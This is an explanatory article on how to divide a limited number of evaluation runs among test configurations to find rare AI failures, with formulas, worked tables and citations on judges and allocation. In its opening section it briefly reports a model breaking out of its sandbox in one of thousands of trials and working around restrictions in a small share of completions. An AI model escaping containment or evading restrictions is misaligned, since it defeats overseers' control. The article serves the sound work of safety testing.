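# Dividing a fixed number of evaluation runs across test configurations to find rare failures

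## What is divided, and what counts as catching a failure?

Before a company releases an AI system, its staff or outside testers run it in prepared situations and look for bad behaviour, such as a payment to the wrong account or help with a crime. Every run takes time and money, so the testers have to decide how to divide a limited number of runs among the situations. Maji and Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, object that standard benchmarks spread the runs evenly, so that a harmless lookup gets as many as an irreversible payment. Software engineers have studied the same problem for ordinary programs since at least the 1980s, and much of the theory comes from them.

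Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one language model, reports about 4,100 pre-release sessions in which another AI model probed the new one in a simulated situation. These sessions covered about 2,100 scenarios, or roughly two sessions each. The audit aims at breadth, and Anthropic uses its scores mainly to compare models. If the model misbehaves in 1% of sessions for one scenario, two sessions will miss it 98% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that some behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of sessions to characterise well, and it regards this as an inherent limit of such tests. In separate testing, an outside partner saw the model break out of its sandbox (a sealed-off test computer) in one of thousands of trials.

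A configuration is a test condition that the evaluator can run repeatedly, such as a prompt, a scenario, or a combination of settings. A run is one execution of the system in one configuration. The budget, B, is the total number of runs the evaluator can make, or their total cost. A judge labels each run as a failure or not, and the failure rate, p, is the probability that a single run of a configuration fails. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "task", "trial" and "grader" to mean roughly configuration, run and judge.

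What counts as a failure depends on the judge, which can be a program that checks a database, a second language model with a list of criteria, or a person. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed under the test's written criteria because the model found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better.

### Why the same configuration can pass once and fail later

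A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually by drawing it at random according to each token's probability. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, so identical requests should produce identical answers.

In practice they often don't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the main reason to changes in batch size. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size changes with traffic. This affects the order in which the chips add up numbers. Because computers round as they go, a different order can give a slightly different sum, and now and then a different token.

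For an agent, meaning a model that acts over many steps with tools, one changed token can alter the rest of the run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 programming tasks, with ten runs per task for each combination of model, software and temperature. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens and then followed different solution strategies, even at temperature 0. One agent solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% all five times, so on more than a third of the tasks it both passed and failed.

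Randomness also comes from outside the model. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists ambiguous task wording, tool errors and delays in outside services among the sources. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), 42% of the cells in a four-task experiment finished in some runs but not others, and the share ranged from 18% to 72% depending on the task.

All of this concerns ordinary task failure, which is common. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) studied harmful behaviour in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*. They ran 5,694 safety-test prompts five times each on the language model Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge found no unsafe answers to 4,923 of the prompts. In a separate round of 150 runs per prompt, 790 of those prompts produced at least one unsafe answer.

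### The basic model

In the simplest model, configuration i has a fixed failure rate pᵢ, and each of its nᵢ runs fails with that probability, independently of the others. The chance that all nᵢ runs pass is then (1 − pᵢ)^nᵢ, so the chance of at least one failure, called the detection probability, is 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^nᵢ.

Both assumptions can fail. The runs are not independent if, for example, they share a faulty tool server, in which case fifty failures may be one event. The failure rate is no longer fixed if a provider updates the model halfway through the test. Broadwater and Broadwater list both assumptions as limitations of their work, and they did not record the exact model revisions their provider served.

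A yes-or-no outcome doesn't record how harmful a failure was, and it relies on the judge's label being correct. In Broadwater and Broadwater, one author scored 200 answers without seeing the judge's labels and agreed with the judge on 80% of them. The judge flagged 76% of the answers that the author called failures, and the author agreed with 81% of the judge's flags. Errors like these distort results most where failures are rarest. If a configuration fails once in 5,000 runs and the judge wrongly flags one clean run in 1,000, false alarms will outnumber real failures by about five to one.

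The basic model also assumes that a failure in one configuration gives no information about any other. Maji and Chowdhury doubt this for their own scenarios, because those that involve the same policy or operation probably share ways of failing. In its simplest form, the model assumes that every run uses the same resources and that the evaluator knows the failure rates and decides the split before the first run.

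No real evaluator knows them. It is still useful to pretend, because known rates give a standard against which to measure any split. Take four configurations and a budget of 1,000 runs of equal cost:

| Configuration | Failure rate | One failure per | Expected failures in 250 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 20 runs | 12.5 |
| B | 1% | 100 runs | 2.5 |
| C | 0.2% | 500 runs | 0.5 |
| D | 0.02% | 5,000 runs | 0.05 |

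An even split gives each configuration 250 runs, which is more than enough to expose A's failure but far too few to be likely to expose D's. The numbers are invented, but a rate like D's is plausible. When Anthropic monitored internal use of its new model, it found the model working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions, less than half of D's rate.

### Three objectives

"Catch as many failures as possible" can mean at least three things, and the best split depends on which of them the evaluator wants.

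Under the any-failure objective, the evaluator maximises the chance of seeing at least one failure anywhere:

P = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^nᵢ

The symbol ∏ᵢ means that the terms for all configurations are multiplied together. The formula suits a release gate where a single failure is enough to stop the launch.

Under the distinct-failure objective, the evaluator maximises the expected number of different failing configurations found, which is the sum of the separate detection probabilities:

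Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^nᵢ]

This one is the relevant one for a team that wants a list of things to repair. Strictly, such a team wants to find different causes, and the formula counts those only if each configuration has its own.

The failure-count objective is the expected number of failed runs, repeats included:

E = Σᵢ nᵢpᵢ

It makes sense for someone who needs many examples of bad behaviour, for instance to train a monitor that will watch for it.

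The letters P and E come from the P-measure and E-measure in software testing, both of which Chen, Tse and Yu (2001) set out in *Proportional sampling strategy*. In their setting, the failure rate is the share of possible inputs that make a program fail, and the randomness comes from how the tester draws inputs. With a language model, the randomness comes from the run itself, but the formulas are the same. Chen and colleagues also note that E approximates P when the failure rates are small enough. The approximation also depends on the number of runs. For 1,000 runs of D, E is 0.2 and P is 0.18, but for 1,000 runs of B, E is 10, while P, being a probability, cannot exceed 1.

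Now take only A and B, with 100 runs to divide between them:

| Runs of A / runs of B | Chance of any failure | Expected failing configurations found | Expected failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 99.4% | 0.99 | 5.0 |
| 50 / 50 | 95.3% | 1.32 | 3.0 |
| 43 / 57 | 93.8% | 1.33 | 2.7 |
| 0 / 100 | 63.4% | 0.63 | 1.0 |

For the any-failure and failure-count objectives, the best split is all 100 runs on A, because a run of A is five times as likely to fail as a run of B, no matter how many runs of A came before. For the distinct-failure objective, the best of the 101 possible splits is 43 runs of A and 57 of B. More than half the budget goes to B, even though it fails less often, because 43 runs of A already have an 89% chance of exposing a failure in A, and further runs of A can add little.

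So with known rates and equal costs, the any-failure and failure-count objectives lead to the same split. When the rates are uncertain, the best splits can differ. Suppose B still has a known failure rate of 1%, but A is replaced with a newly written configuration, N, which the evaluator thinks is equally likely to be harmless or to fail in 3% of runs. On average N fails in 1.5% of runs, more than B, so the expected failure count is highest with all 100 runs on N. But that plan has a 52% chance of finding no failures, mostly because N may be harmless. The chance of finding any failure is highest, at 65%, with 77 runs on B and 23 on N. For the distinct-failure objective, the best split is 65 runs on B and 35 on N.

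### Severity and cost

None of the three formulas accounts for the severity of a failure. The usual fix is to multiply each configuration's term by a severity weight sᵢ, which makes the failure count Σᵢ sᵢnᵢpᵢ. Maji and Chowdhury did this for an airline booking agent with 70 scenarios. They scored a failure 5 if the scenario called for an irreversible action and 1 if it only involved looking something up. Changes to a booking scored 4 if they included a payment or a confirmation step and 3 otherwise. In the running example, A with a weight of 1 and B with a weight of 5 tie at 0.05 severity points per run.

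The choice of scale therefore determines much of the allocation. Maji and Chowdhury set their scores by rule before testing, and they warn that a badly specified score could direct runs away from scenarios that matter. Their objective also gives full credit for repeated failures of the same scenario, and they acknowledge that finding more failures need not mean finding more varied ones.

Runs can also differ in price. A long agent session with many tool calls may cost many times as much as a single question. If a run of configuration i costs cᵢ, the limit on the budget becomes Σᵢ cᵢnᵢ ≤ B, and the evaluator should compare gains per dollar instead of gains per run. Suppose a run of configuration A costs ten dollars and a run of configuration B costs one dollar. A then yields 0.005 expected failures per dollar and B yields 0.01, so B is the better choice for the failure count, although A fails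 five times as often.

### Finding failures and estimating how often they occur

Chen and colleagues distinguish between two purposes of testing, detecting faults so that they can be fixed and assessing the software's reliability. The three objectives all serve detection. Assessment is meant to estimate the failure rate that users will encounter, Σᵢ wᵢpᵢ, where the deployment weight wᵢ is the share of real use in configuration i.

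If A, B, C and D each made up a quarter of real use, the overall failure rate would be about 1.56%. An evaluator who put all 1,000 runs on A would expect 50 failures, more than from any other split, and a measured rate of 5%. That is more than three times the true overall rate, and the evaluator could not correct it afterward because there would be no data on B, C and D.

A test can also estimate the overall failure rate accurately while missing many of the prompts that fail. In the experiment by Broadwater and Broadwater, Qwen's overall rate of unsafe answers barely changed, from 7.50% with five runs per prompt to 7.54% with 150, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer rose from 771 to 1,554. With a second model, Gemma 3n E4B, the overall rate was 0.63% both times, while the number of failing prompts rose from 84 to 290. Short tests miss prompts that fail once in fifty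 or a hundred runs, and these prompts hardly affect the average.

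## How many runs does it take to see a rare failure?

If a configuration has failure rate p, the probability of seeing at least one failure in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which can be very low when n is small. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports failures in about 5.5% of runs at temperature 0. A prompt with a 5.5% failure rate would produce no failures in three runs 84% of the time.

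To plan a test, an evaluator needs the formula the other way round. Let c be the detection probability the evaluator wants. Setting 1 − (1 − p)^n equal to c gives (1 − p)^n = 1 − c, and taking logarithms of both sides gives

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

rounded up to a whole run. For configuration B, which fails in 1% of runs, and a wanted probability of 95%, this is −2.9957 / −0.01005 = 298.07, so the evaluator needs 299 runs.

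| Failure rate | Runs for 50% detection | Runs for 95% | Runs for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (A) | 14 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% (B) | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.2% (C) | 347 | 1,497 | 2,301 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.02% (D) | 3,466 | 14,978 | 23,024 |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 0.001% | 69,315 | 299,572 | 460,515 |

Detecting a failure that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many runs for the same chance of success. Raising the chance of detection from 50% to 95% takes a bit more than four times as many runs, and raising it from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more. The evaluator in the running example has 1,000 runs and cannot reach 95% for C or D, even by using every run on just one of them.

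A failure that happens on average once in 10,000 runs has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a set of 10,000 runs. The average is one failure per set, but some sets contain two or three and 37% contain none.

### The rule of three

For small p, the values of n in the 95% column are approximately 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and that of 1 − p is close to −p. Solving for p gives the detection threshold, which is the smallest failure rate that n runs would reveal with 95% probability. The threshold is approximately 3/n, and its exact value is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

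Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It is usually credited to Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 medical article "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?", although *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) also cites a 1981 paper by Louis. Hanley and Lippman-Hand imagined a new contrast agent for X-rays. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients given the new one had such a reaction. By the rule of three, the new agent's rate could still be as high as 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the old agent's. It would take about 2,000 patients without a reaction to bring the limit down to the old rate.

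*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule of three to surgeons who report operations without complications, provided there were more than 30 patients. With fewer patients, the rule overstates the upper limit on the complication rate. *REIN* (2026) gives exact upper limits for the chance that a language model answers a question correctly after several attempts have all been wrong. The limit is 31% after 8 attempts (the rule of three gives 37.5%), 17% after 16 (19%), 8.9% after 32 (9.4%) and 4.6% after 64 (4.7%).

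If the true failure rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures in the runs would have been less than 5%. How reassuring that result should be also depends on what someone believed about the failure rate beforehand.

In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) gave the language model Qwen3-8B extra training so that it would compare secret tokens without leaking information through the time the comparison takes. The original and retrained models would typically show no failures in 2,000 runs each. That would put a limit of 0.15% on each failure rate but leave open whether the training helped. Telling the two rates apart took a few hundred thousand runs.

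### Splitting the budget raises the threshold

An evaluator who divides B runs evenly over K configurations has B/K runs for each, which raises the detection threshold in each about K-fold, to about 3K/B. With a thousand runs, the threshold is 0.30% for a single configuration, 1.19% for each of four, 5.8% for each of 20, and 26% for each of 100. Even the threshold with four configurations is above B's failure rate. These thresholds apply to each configuration separately. If all the configurations failed at the same rate, the chance of seeing at least one failure across all the runs would not depend on the split, which matters when choosing between repeating one prompt and trying many.

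The same arithmetic applies to subgroups in medical trials. A children's flu vaccine trial, *Reactogenicity of an Inactivated, Split-Virion Quadrivalent Influenza Vaccine in Infants and Children*, was planned to have a 95% chance of seeing a side effect that affects one child in 200, using all 600 children in a season. Within one age group of 300, a side effect had to affect one child in 100 for the trial to have the same chance of seeing it, and within a batch of 100 children, one in 33.

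Some tests of AI agents are split much more finely. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) discusses tests for dangerous abilities that cut a long task into milestones and run the agent a few times from each. In one example, there are ten runs at each of four milestones. An agent that passes a given milestone a quarter of the time would still have a more than 5% chance of failing all ten runs there.

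Mao (2026), in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, nearly drew a false conclusion from cells with too few trials. Mao had three small language models call a tool repeatedly and made the tool fail at random, at eight preset rates from 20% down to 0.01%. The hypothesis was that a model would explain failures at greater length as they became rarer, until they became so rare that its explanations collapsed. Each rate had 30 cells, one for every combination of model and test conditions, and at the six lower rates each cell had 50 trials.

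At the three lowest failure rates (0.1%, 0.05% and 0.01%), all 90 cells recorded no failures. The models therefore had nothing to explain, which looked on a graph like the predicted collapse in explanation length. Mao then checked the failure counts and calculated (1 − p)^50, the chance of seeing no failures in 50 runs, for each rate. The expected number of empty cells was 28.5, 29.3 and 29.9 out of 30, respectively. Mao later forced one failure into each empty cell. Where the models had to explain a failure immediately, their explanations levelled off at 17 to 19 words rather than collapsing.

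The 90 empty cells were also weaker evidence than 90 independent cells would have been, because Mao used the same random seed for every cell at a given rate. If the cells at each rate therefore shared one sequence of draws, they amount to three independent cells in total, and the chance that all would be empty was 92%, compared with 9% for 90 independent cells.

Testers can miss a rare outcome even when its rate is above the 95% threshold. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (Anand, Wang and Du, 2026) tested a simple program that attempts the steps of a task in random order. In one setting, the program's calculated success rate was one in 70 attempts, or 1.43%, but it never succeeded in 256 attempts. That rate is above the 95% threshold for 256 runs, which is 1.16%, and the chance of seeing no successes was 2.5%. A chance that small matters little for one configuration, but misses become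 likely when a test covers many. An evaluator with 100 configurations, each failing at exactly its 95% threshold, should expect to see no failures in five of them.

### Waiting for a second failure

An evaluator may be unwilling to act on a single failure, which could be a fault in the test environment. Any one of the n runs can be the one that fails, so the chance of exactly one failure is np(1 − p)^(n−1), and the chance of at least two is

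1 − (1 − p)^n − np(1 − p)^(n−1)

For small p, the probability of seeing a failure at least twice in n runs is close to 1 − e^(−m)(1 + m), where m = np is the expected number of failures. This probability reaches 95% when m is 4.74, so seeing a failure twice takes about 4.7/p runs, compared with 3/p to see it once. Seeing it three times takes about 6.3/p. For B, the exact number of runs is 299 to see the failure once and 473 to see it twice.

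That is 58% more runs, which an evaluator with a large budget may well accept. The requirement is much harder to meet with a small budget, because when the expected number of failures, m, is far below 1, the chance of two failures is about m²/2. In 250 runs of D, m is 0.05, so the chance of seeing one failure is 4.9% and the chance of seeing two is 0.12%. For failures this rare, it makes more sense to read the record of the first one closely than to wait for another.

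### When the judge makes mistakes

So far we have assumed that the judge is always right. In practice, a judge flags a share s of real failures (its sensitivity) and a share f of clean runs (its false-flag rate). How these rates affect detection depends on whether a person checks the flags.

If someone reads every flagged run and always reaches the correct verdict, false flags only add reading time, but failures the judge misses stay undetected because nobody reads unflagged runs. With a judge of sensitivity s, each run reveals a failure with probability sp, so the detection probability becomes 1 − (1 − sp)^n and the number of runs needed grows by a factor of about 1/s. At a sensitivity of 76%, like that of the judge in Broadwater and Broadwater's experiment, B needs 393 runs instead of 299.

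Some judges are far worse. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a language model judging the conversations of a transaction agent in commercial use caught about a fifth of the failure patterns. If it also caught a fifth of the individual failures, B would need 1,497 runs, as many as C needs with a perfect judge. The calculation also assumes that the judge misses failures at random. If it always overlooks one kind of failure, extra runs will never reveal that kind. *Catching One in Five* concludes that when a judge like this flags nothing, only independent human checks can put a limit on the true failure rate.

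If nobody reviews the flags, false ones become a problem as well. The expected share of flagged runs is

sp + f(1 − p)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for p to recover the true failure rate from the flags, a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same relation to convert a tolerable failure rate into a tolerable flag rate.

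When failures are rare, false flags can outnumber real ones, so a single flag after a long clean record may well be false. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn screening programme in which about 13,000 babies tested negative before the daughter of one of the authors tested positive for a metabolic disorder that affects about one child in 250,000. They estimated the test's false-positive rate at one in 14,000, based on the record so far and advice from medical experts. Given these figures, the chance that she had the disorder was about 5%.

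An evaluator who cannot review flags can require a minimum number of them before concluding that a configuration produces failures. Suppose one configuration is run 1,000 times, and the judge wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless runs and catches 90% of failures. A harmless configuration would receive two flags on average, with a 5.2% chance of at least five and a 1.6% chance of at least six. An evaluator who tolerates at most a 5% risk of a false alarm must therefore require six flags.

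Suppose the configuration fails in 0.5% of runs. A perfect judge would have a 99.3% chance of catching at least one failure, and the imperfect judge would have a 98.9% chance if someone reviewed its flags. Without review, the imperfect judge would raise about 6.5 flags on average, and the chance of reaching the required six is only 63%. Requiring only five flags would raise that chance to 78%, but would push the false-alarm risk just over the limit.

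With an even split of the running example, each configuration has 250 runs and the minimum falls to three flags. The last column of the table uses the same imperfect judge, without review:

| Configuration | At least one failure, perfect judge | At least two failures, perfect judge | At least three flags, imperfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (5%) | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| B (1%) | 91.9% | 71.4% | 51.8% |
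| C (0.2%) | 39.4% | 9.0% | 7.1% |
| D (0.02%) | 4.9% | 0.1% | 1.8% |

The 1.8% for D means very little, because a configuration that never fails would reach three flags 1.4% of the time.

More runs help much less here than with a perfect judge. Once failures are well below the false-flag rate, the evaluator has to distinguish a small surplus of flags from chance variation in the number of false flags. That variation grows with the square root of n, so halving the failure rate roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. For D, a 95% chance of detection with a 5% risk of a false alarm takes about 700,000 runs, compared with about 15,000 with a perfect judge.

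Even that assumes the evaluator knows the false-flag rate almost exactly. If it were 0.22% instead of 0.2%, a harmless configuration would look much like D. Measuring that rate is itself a rare-event problem. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), a check of 200 answers found three false positives from one judge and one from another. One false positive in 200 is compatible with a rate of up to about 2.4%, so a judge that seems accurate in such a check could still raise 24 false flags in 1,000 clean runs. To show with 95% confidence that a judge's false-flag rate is no higher than 0.2%, an evaluator would have to label about 1,500 clean runs by hand and find that the judge had flagged none of them.

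## How should runs be divided when failure rates are known?

Suppose the evaluator knows every failure rate, all runs cost the same, and the aim is to see at least one failure anywhere. The best plan is then to spend the whole budget on the configuration that fails most often. To prove it, call the highest failure rate p₁. Every other configuration passes at least as often as that one, so each factor 1 − pᵢ is at least 1 − p₁, and

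chance of no failures = ∏ᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^nᵢ ≥ ∏ᵢ (1 − p₁)^nᵢ = (1 − p₁)^B

The last expression is the chance of no failures when all B runs go to the configuration with rate p₁, so no other split can make that chance lower.

In the running example, 40 runs of A have an 87% chance of producing at least one failure, while 10 runs of each configuration have a 47% chance. With the full 1,000 runs, the choice hardly matters for this objective, because even an even split has only about a one in eight million chance of finding no failures.

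If costs differ, it helps to take logarithms. Let rᵢ = −ln(1 − pᵢ), which is almost equal to pᵢ when failures are rare (0.01005 for B). The logarithm of the chance of no failures is −Σᵢ rᵢnᵢ, so each run of configuration i lowers it by rᵢ, however many runs came before. The evaluator should therefore spend the money on the configuration with the highest rᵢ/cᵢ, except for any remainder too small to buy another run of it.

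Knowing only the order of the failure rates is enough to compare many plans. Chan, Chen and Tse (1997), in *On the Effectiveness of Test Case Allocation Schemes in Partition Testing*, rank the parts of a program from most to least failure-prone. One plan is at least as likely as another to find a failure if it gives at least as many tests to the first part, to the first two combined, to the first three combined, and so on. By this rule, 400, 200, 300 and 100 runs of A, B, C and D do at least as well as an even split, even though C gets more runs than the more failure-prone B. Chan and colleagues suggest guessing the order from the complexity of each function or from the failures of earlier versions.

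They also point out that nobody runs every test in one part of the program, although the argument for doing so is obvious. A program with several faults will usually fail in several parts, and tests confined to one part cannot reveal faults in the others. Testers may also have other requirements, such as trying every function at least once.

### Why the runs spread out again

Under the distinct-failure objective, a second failure of A is worth nothing. After n runs of a configuration, the next one adds to the expected number of failing configurations found only if it fails and all n earlier runs passed. Its marginal value is therefore

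p(1 − p)^n

The marginal value of a run starts at p, the configuration's failure rate, and is multiplied by 1 − p after each run. For A it starts at 0.05 and falls to 0.0097 after 32 runs, slightly less than the 0.01 that a first run of B would add. The evaluator should then switch to B for a while.

The runs also spread out when only one configuration has a failure and the evaluator doesn't know which. Let wᵢ be the probability that the failure is in configuration i, and pᵢ the chance that a run there would show it. The probability of finding it is

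Σᵢ wᵢ[1 − (1 − pᵢ)^nᵢ]

Each clean run of a configuration makes it less likely that the failure is there, so running the other configurations becomes more worthwhile. If every wᵢ is 1 instead, the same formula gives the expected number of failing configurations found. If wᵢ is a severity weight, the formula gives the expected total severity of the failures found, counting each failing configuration once. The same derivation covers all of these cases.

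### The Lagrangian solution

The evaluator wants to maximize Σᵢ wᵢ[1 − (1 − pᵢ)^nᵢ] while keeping the total cost, Σᵢ cᵢnᵢ, within B. For now, let the numbers of runs be fractions. Since (1 − pᵢ)^nᵢ equals e^(−rᵢnᵢ), differentiation gives the marginal value.

The method of Lagrange multipliers replaces the budget limit with a price, λ, for each unit of budget. The evaluator maximises the gain minus the price paid, then adjusts λ until the spending matches the budget:

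L = Σᵢ wᵢ(1 − e^(−rᵢnᵢ)) − λ(Σᵢ cᵢnᵢ − B)

Setting the derivative with respect to nᵢ to zero gives

wᵢrᵢe^(−rᵢnᵢ) = λcᵢ

The left side is the gain from a little more testing of configuration i and the right side is what that testing costs at the price λ. Solving for nᵢ gives ln(wᵢrᵢ/(λcᵢ))/rᵢ. This number is negative when wᵢrᵢ is below λcᵢ, which means that even the first run isn't worth its price, and the configuration should get nothing. So the full solution is

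nᵢ = max(0, ln(wᵢrᵢ/(λcᵢ)) / rᵢ)

A short argument shows that the formula gives a maximum, which a zero derivative alone does not guarantee. *Search Theory* (Richardson, 1986) gives a version based on Everett's 1963 work. For a given λ, the formula maximises gain minus λ times the number of runs for each configuration separately, and therefore in total. Let G and C be the gain and number of runs of the resulting plan, and G′ and C′ those of any other plan that uses no more runs. Then G − λC ≥ G′ − λC′, so G − G′ ≥ λ(C − C′) ≥ 0, and no plan with the same number of runs can gain more.

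It remains to find λ. Total spending falls as λ rises, so a computer can try a value, see whether the plan costs too much or too little, and halve the range each time. With a handful of configurations, a calculator is enough. Putting the formula for nᵢ into the budget and solving for λ gives

ln λ = [Σᵢ (cᵢ/rᵢ) ln(wᵢrᵢ/cᵢ) − B] / Σᵢ (cᵢ/rᵢ)

where the sums cover only the configurations that receive runs. The evaluator has to guess which those are and then check.

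### The best split for A, B, C and D

In the running example all the weights and costs are 1. If we guess that all four configurations get runs, λ comes out at 0.000224 and D is due to receive −577 runs, so the guess was wrong. Without D, ln λ is (−3,619.3 − 1,000)/618.5 = −7.469, and λ is 0.000571. D's r of 0.0002 is below that, which confirms that D should get nothing. The formula then gives 87.7 runs to A, 285.4 to B and 626.9 to C. Rounding them gives the best split in whole runs:

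| Configuration | Runs, best split | Chance of finding its failure | Runs, even split | Chance of finding its failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (5%) | 88 | 98.9% | 250 | over 99.9% |
| B (1%) | 285 | 94.3% | 250 | 91.9% |
| C (0.2%) | 627 | 71.5% | 250 | 39.4% |
| D (0.02%) | 0 | 0% | 250 | 4.9% |
| Expected failing configurations found | | 2.65 | | 2.36 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from C. The even split uses about 160 runs on A after a failure has almost certainly appeared, and another 250 on D, where they have a 4.9% chance of finding one. Moving most of those runs to C raises the chance of finding a failure there by 32 percentage points.

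Two simpler rules do worse than the even split here. Dividing the runs in proportion to the failure rates gives configuration A 804 runs and finds 1.86 failing configurations on average. Dividing them in inverse proportion, so that rarer failures get more runs, gives configuration D 889 runs and finds only 0.68 on average. The second rule gives every configuration a similar chance of showing its failure, but with this budget that chance is only 16 to 19%.

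### What λ means, and who gets nothing

λ is the value of one more unit of budget. At 1,000 runs, an extra run would raise the expected number of failing configurations found by about 0.00057. At that rate it takes roughly 1,750 more runs to find one more failing configuration, and in practice somewhat more, because λ falls as the budget grows. An evaluator who can put a price on a discovery can use λ to decide whether to ask for more money.

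λ also sets the cut-off. With equal weights and costs, a configuration receives no runs if its r is at or below λ, which here means a failure rate below about 0.057%. Just above the cut-off the number of runs climbs steeply. At the same λ, a configuration with a failure rate of 0.06% would get 84 runs and one with 0.1% would get 561.

The number of runs then reaches a peak and falls again. The derivative of ln(r/λ)/r is (1 − ln(r/λ))/r², which is zero when r = eλ. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) uses the same formula, with the same cut-off and peak, to divide a language model's repeated attempts among problems. In the running example, the peak is at a failure rate of about 0.155%, where a configuration would get 645 runs. C is close to the peak. Configurations that fail more often need fewer runs because their failures show up quickly, and those well below the peak would use a lot of the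 budget for little chance of finding a failure.

Both the cut-off and the peak move towards rarer failures as the budget grows:

| Budget | A | B | C | D | Found, best split | Found, even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 43 | 57 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 88 | 285 | 627 | 0 | 2.65 | 2.36 |
| 3,000 | 113 | 414 | 1,271 | 1,202 | 3.12 | 2.92 |
| 10,000 | 137 | 538 | 1,893 | 7,432 | 3.75 | 3.39 |

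Increasing the budget from 100 to 10,000 runs only about triples the number of runs A gets. Most of the additional runs go to D, which got none with a budget of 1,000.

If D is the dangerous configuration, giving it zero runs may be hard to accept. A larger weight for D can account for this. If finding D's failure is worth five times as much as finding any of the others, the best split of 1,000 runs becomes about 78, 236, 377 and 309. D's 309 runs have a 6% chance of finding its failure, and the expected number of failing configurations found, counted without weights, drops from 2.65 to 2.48. Whether this split is better depends entirely on whether the factor of five is right.

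### Choosing one run at a time

Nobody can make 87.7 runs, and rounding doesn't always give the right total. With 3,000 runs, for instance, rounding each number to the nearest whole gives 3,001. A greedy algorithm avoids the problem, and needs no λ:

1. Start with no runs anywhere.
2. For each configuration, calculate wᵢpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^nᵢ, where nᵢ is the number of runs it has so far.
3. Give the next run to the configuration with the largest value, and repeat until the budget is gone.

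The whole division can be calculated before the first real run. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same rule to divide a budget of language model answers among questions, with the aim of solving as many questions as possible.

In the running example, the first 32 runs go to A and the 33rd goes to B. A and B then share the runs until A has 63 and B has 161. The 225th run is the first to go to C. After 1,000 runs, A has 88, B has 285, C has 627 and D has none. D gets its first run at the 1,650th.

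Greedy algorithms often fail, because a choice that looks best now can spoil later ones. When all runs cost the same, that can't happen here. Write the marginal values of each configuration in a column, with its first run at the top:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.0002 |
| Second run | 0.0475 | 0.0099 | 0.001996 | 0.00019996 |
| Third run | 0.045125 | 0.009801 | 0.001992 | 0.00019992 |

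Any plan with B runs takes the top n₁ entries of the first column, the top n₂ of the second and so on, and its total value is the sum of those B entries. That sum cannot exceed the sum of the B largest entries in the table. Each column decreases from top to bottom, so the largest entry not yet taken is always the next one in some column, and the greedy algorithm takes that entry. After B steps it has taken the B largest entries, so no other plan has a higher total value.

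The proof uses only one property of the detection formula, that each extra run of a configuration adds less than the one before. Shi, Zhang and Qin (2015), in *A Faster Algorithm for the Resource Allocation Problem with Convex Cost Functions*, also treat the general problem as a search for the best entries in a set of ordered lists. They credit the greedy method to Gross and say Fox and others rediscovered it. Their faster algorithm takes entries in blocks, which matters when there are far more units to allocate than here.

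The greedy order also helps if testing ends early. Suppose an earlier release date stops testing after 500 runs. An evaluator who followed the greedy order would have found 2.21 failing configurations on average, the highest average possible for 500 runs. One who had started with C's 627 runs, planning to test A and B later, would have found 0.63 on average.

### When runs have different costs

If runs differ in cost, the natural change is to give each run to the configuration with the largest gain per dollar, wᵢpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^nᵢ/cᵢ. This usually works well, but it can miss the best plan because the budget may not divide evenly into whole runs.

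Suppose the budget is ten dollars and there are two configurations. A run of the first costs six dollars and fails 7% of the time, while a run of the second costs five dollars and fails 5% of the time. The greedy algorithm chooses the first because it has more expected discoveries per dollar (0.0117 versus 0.01). The remaining four dollars are not enough for another run, so the expected number of failing configurations found is 0.07. Two runs of the second configuration would have used the whole budget and raised that number to 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975.

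In *The Role of the Neyman-Pearson Lemma In the Theory of Discrete Search*, Kadane (1967) considered an object hidden in one of several boxes, where each look in a box uses part of a fixed budget and may miss the object. His rule orders the looks by how much each adds to the probability of finding the object per unit of budget. If the looks taken so far use up the budget exactly, the plan is optimal. Otherwise it may not be, and finding the best plan is like the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag of limited size.

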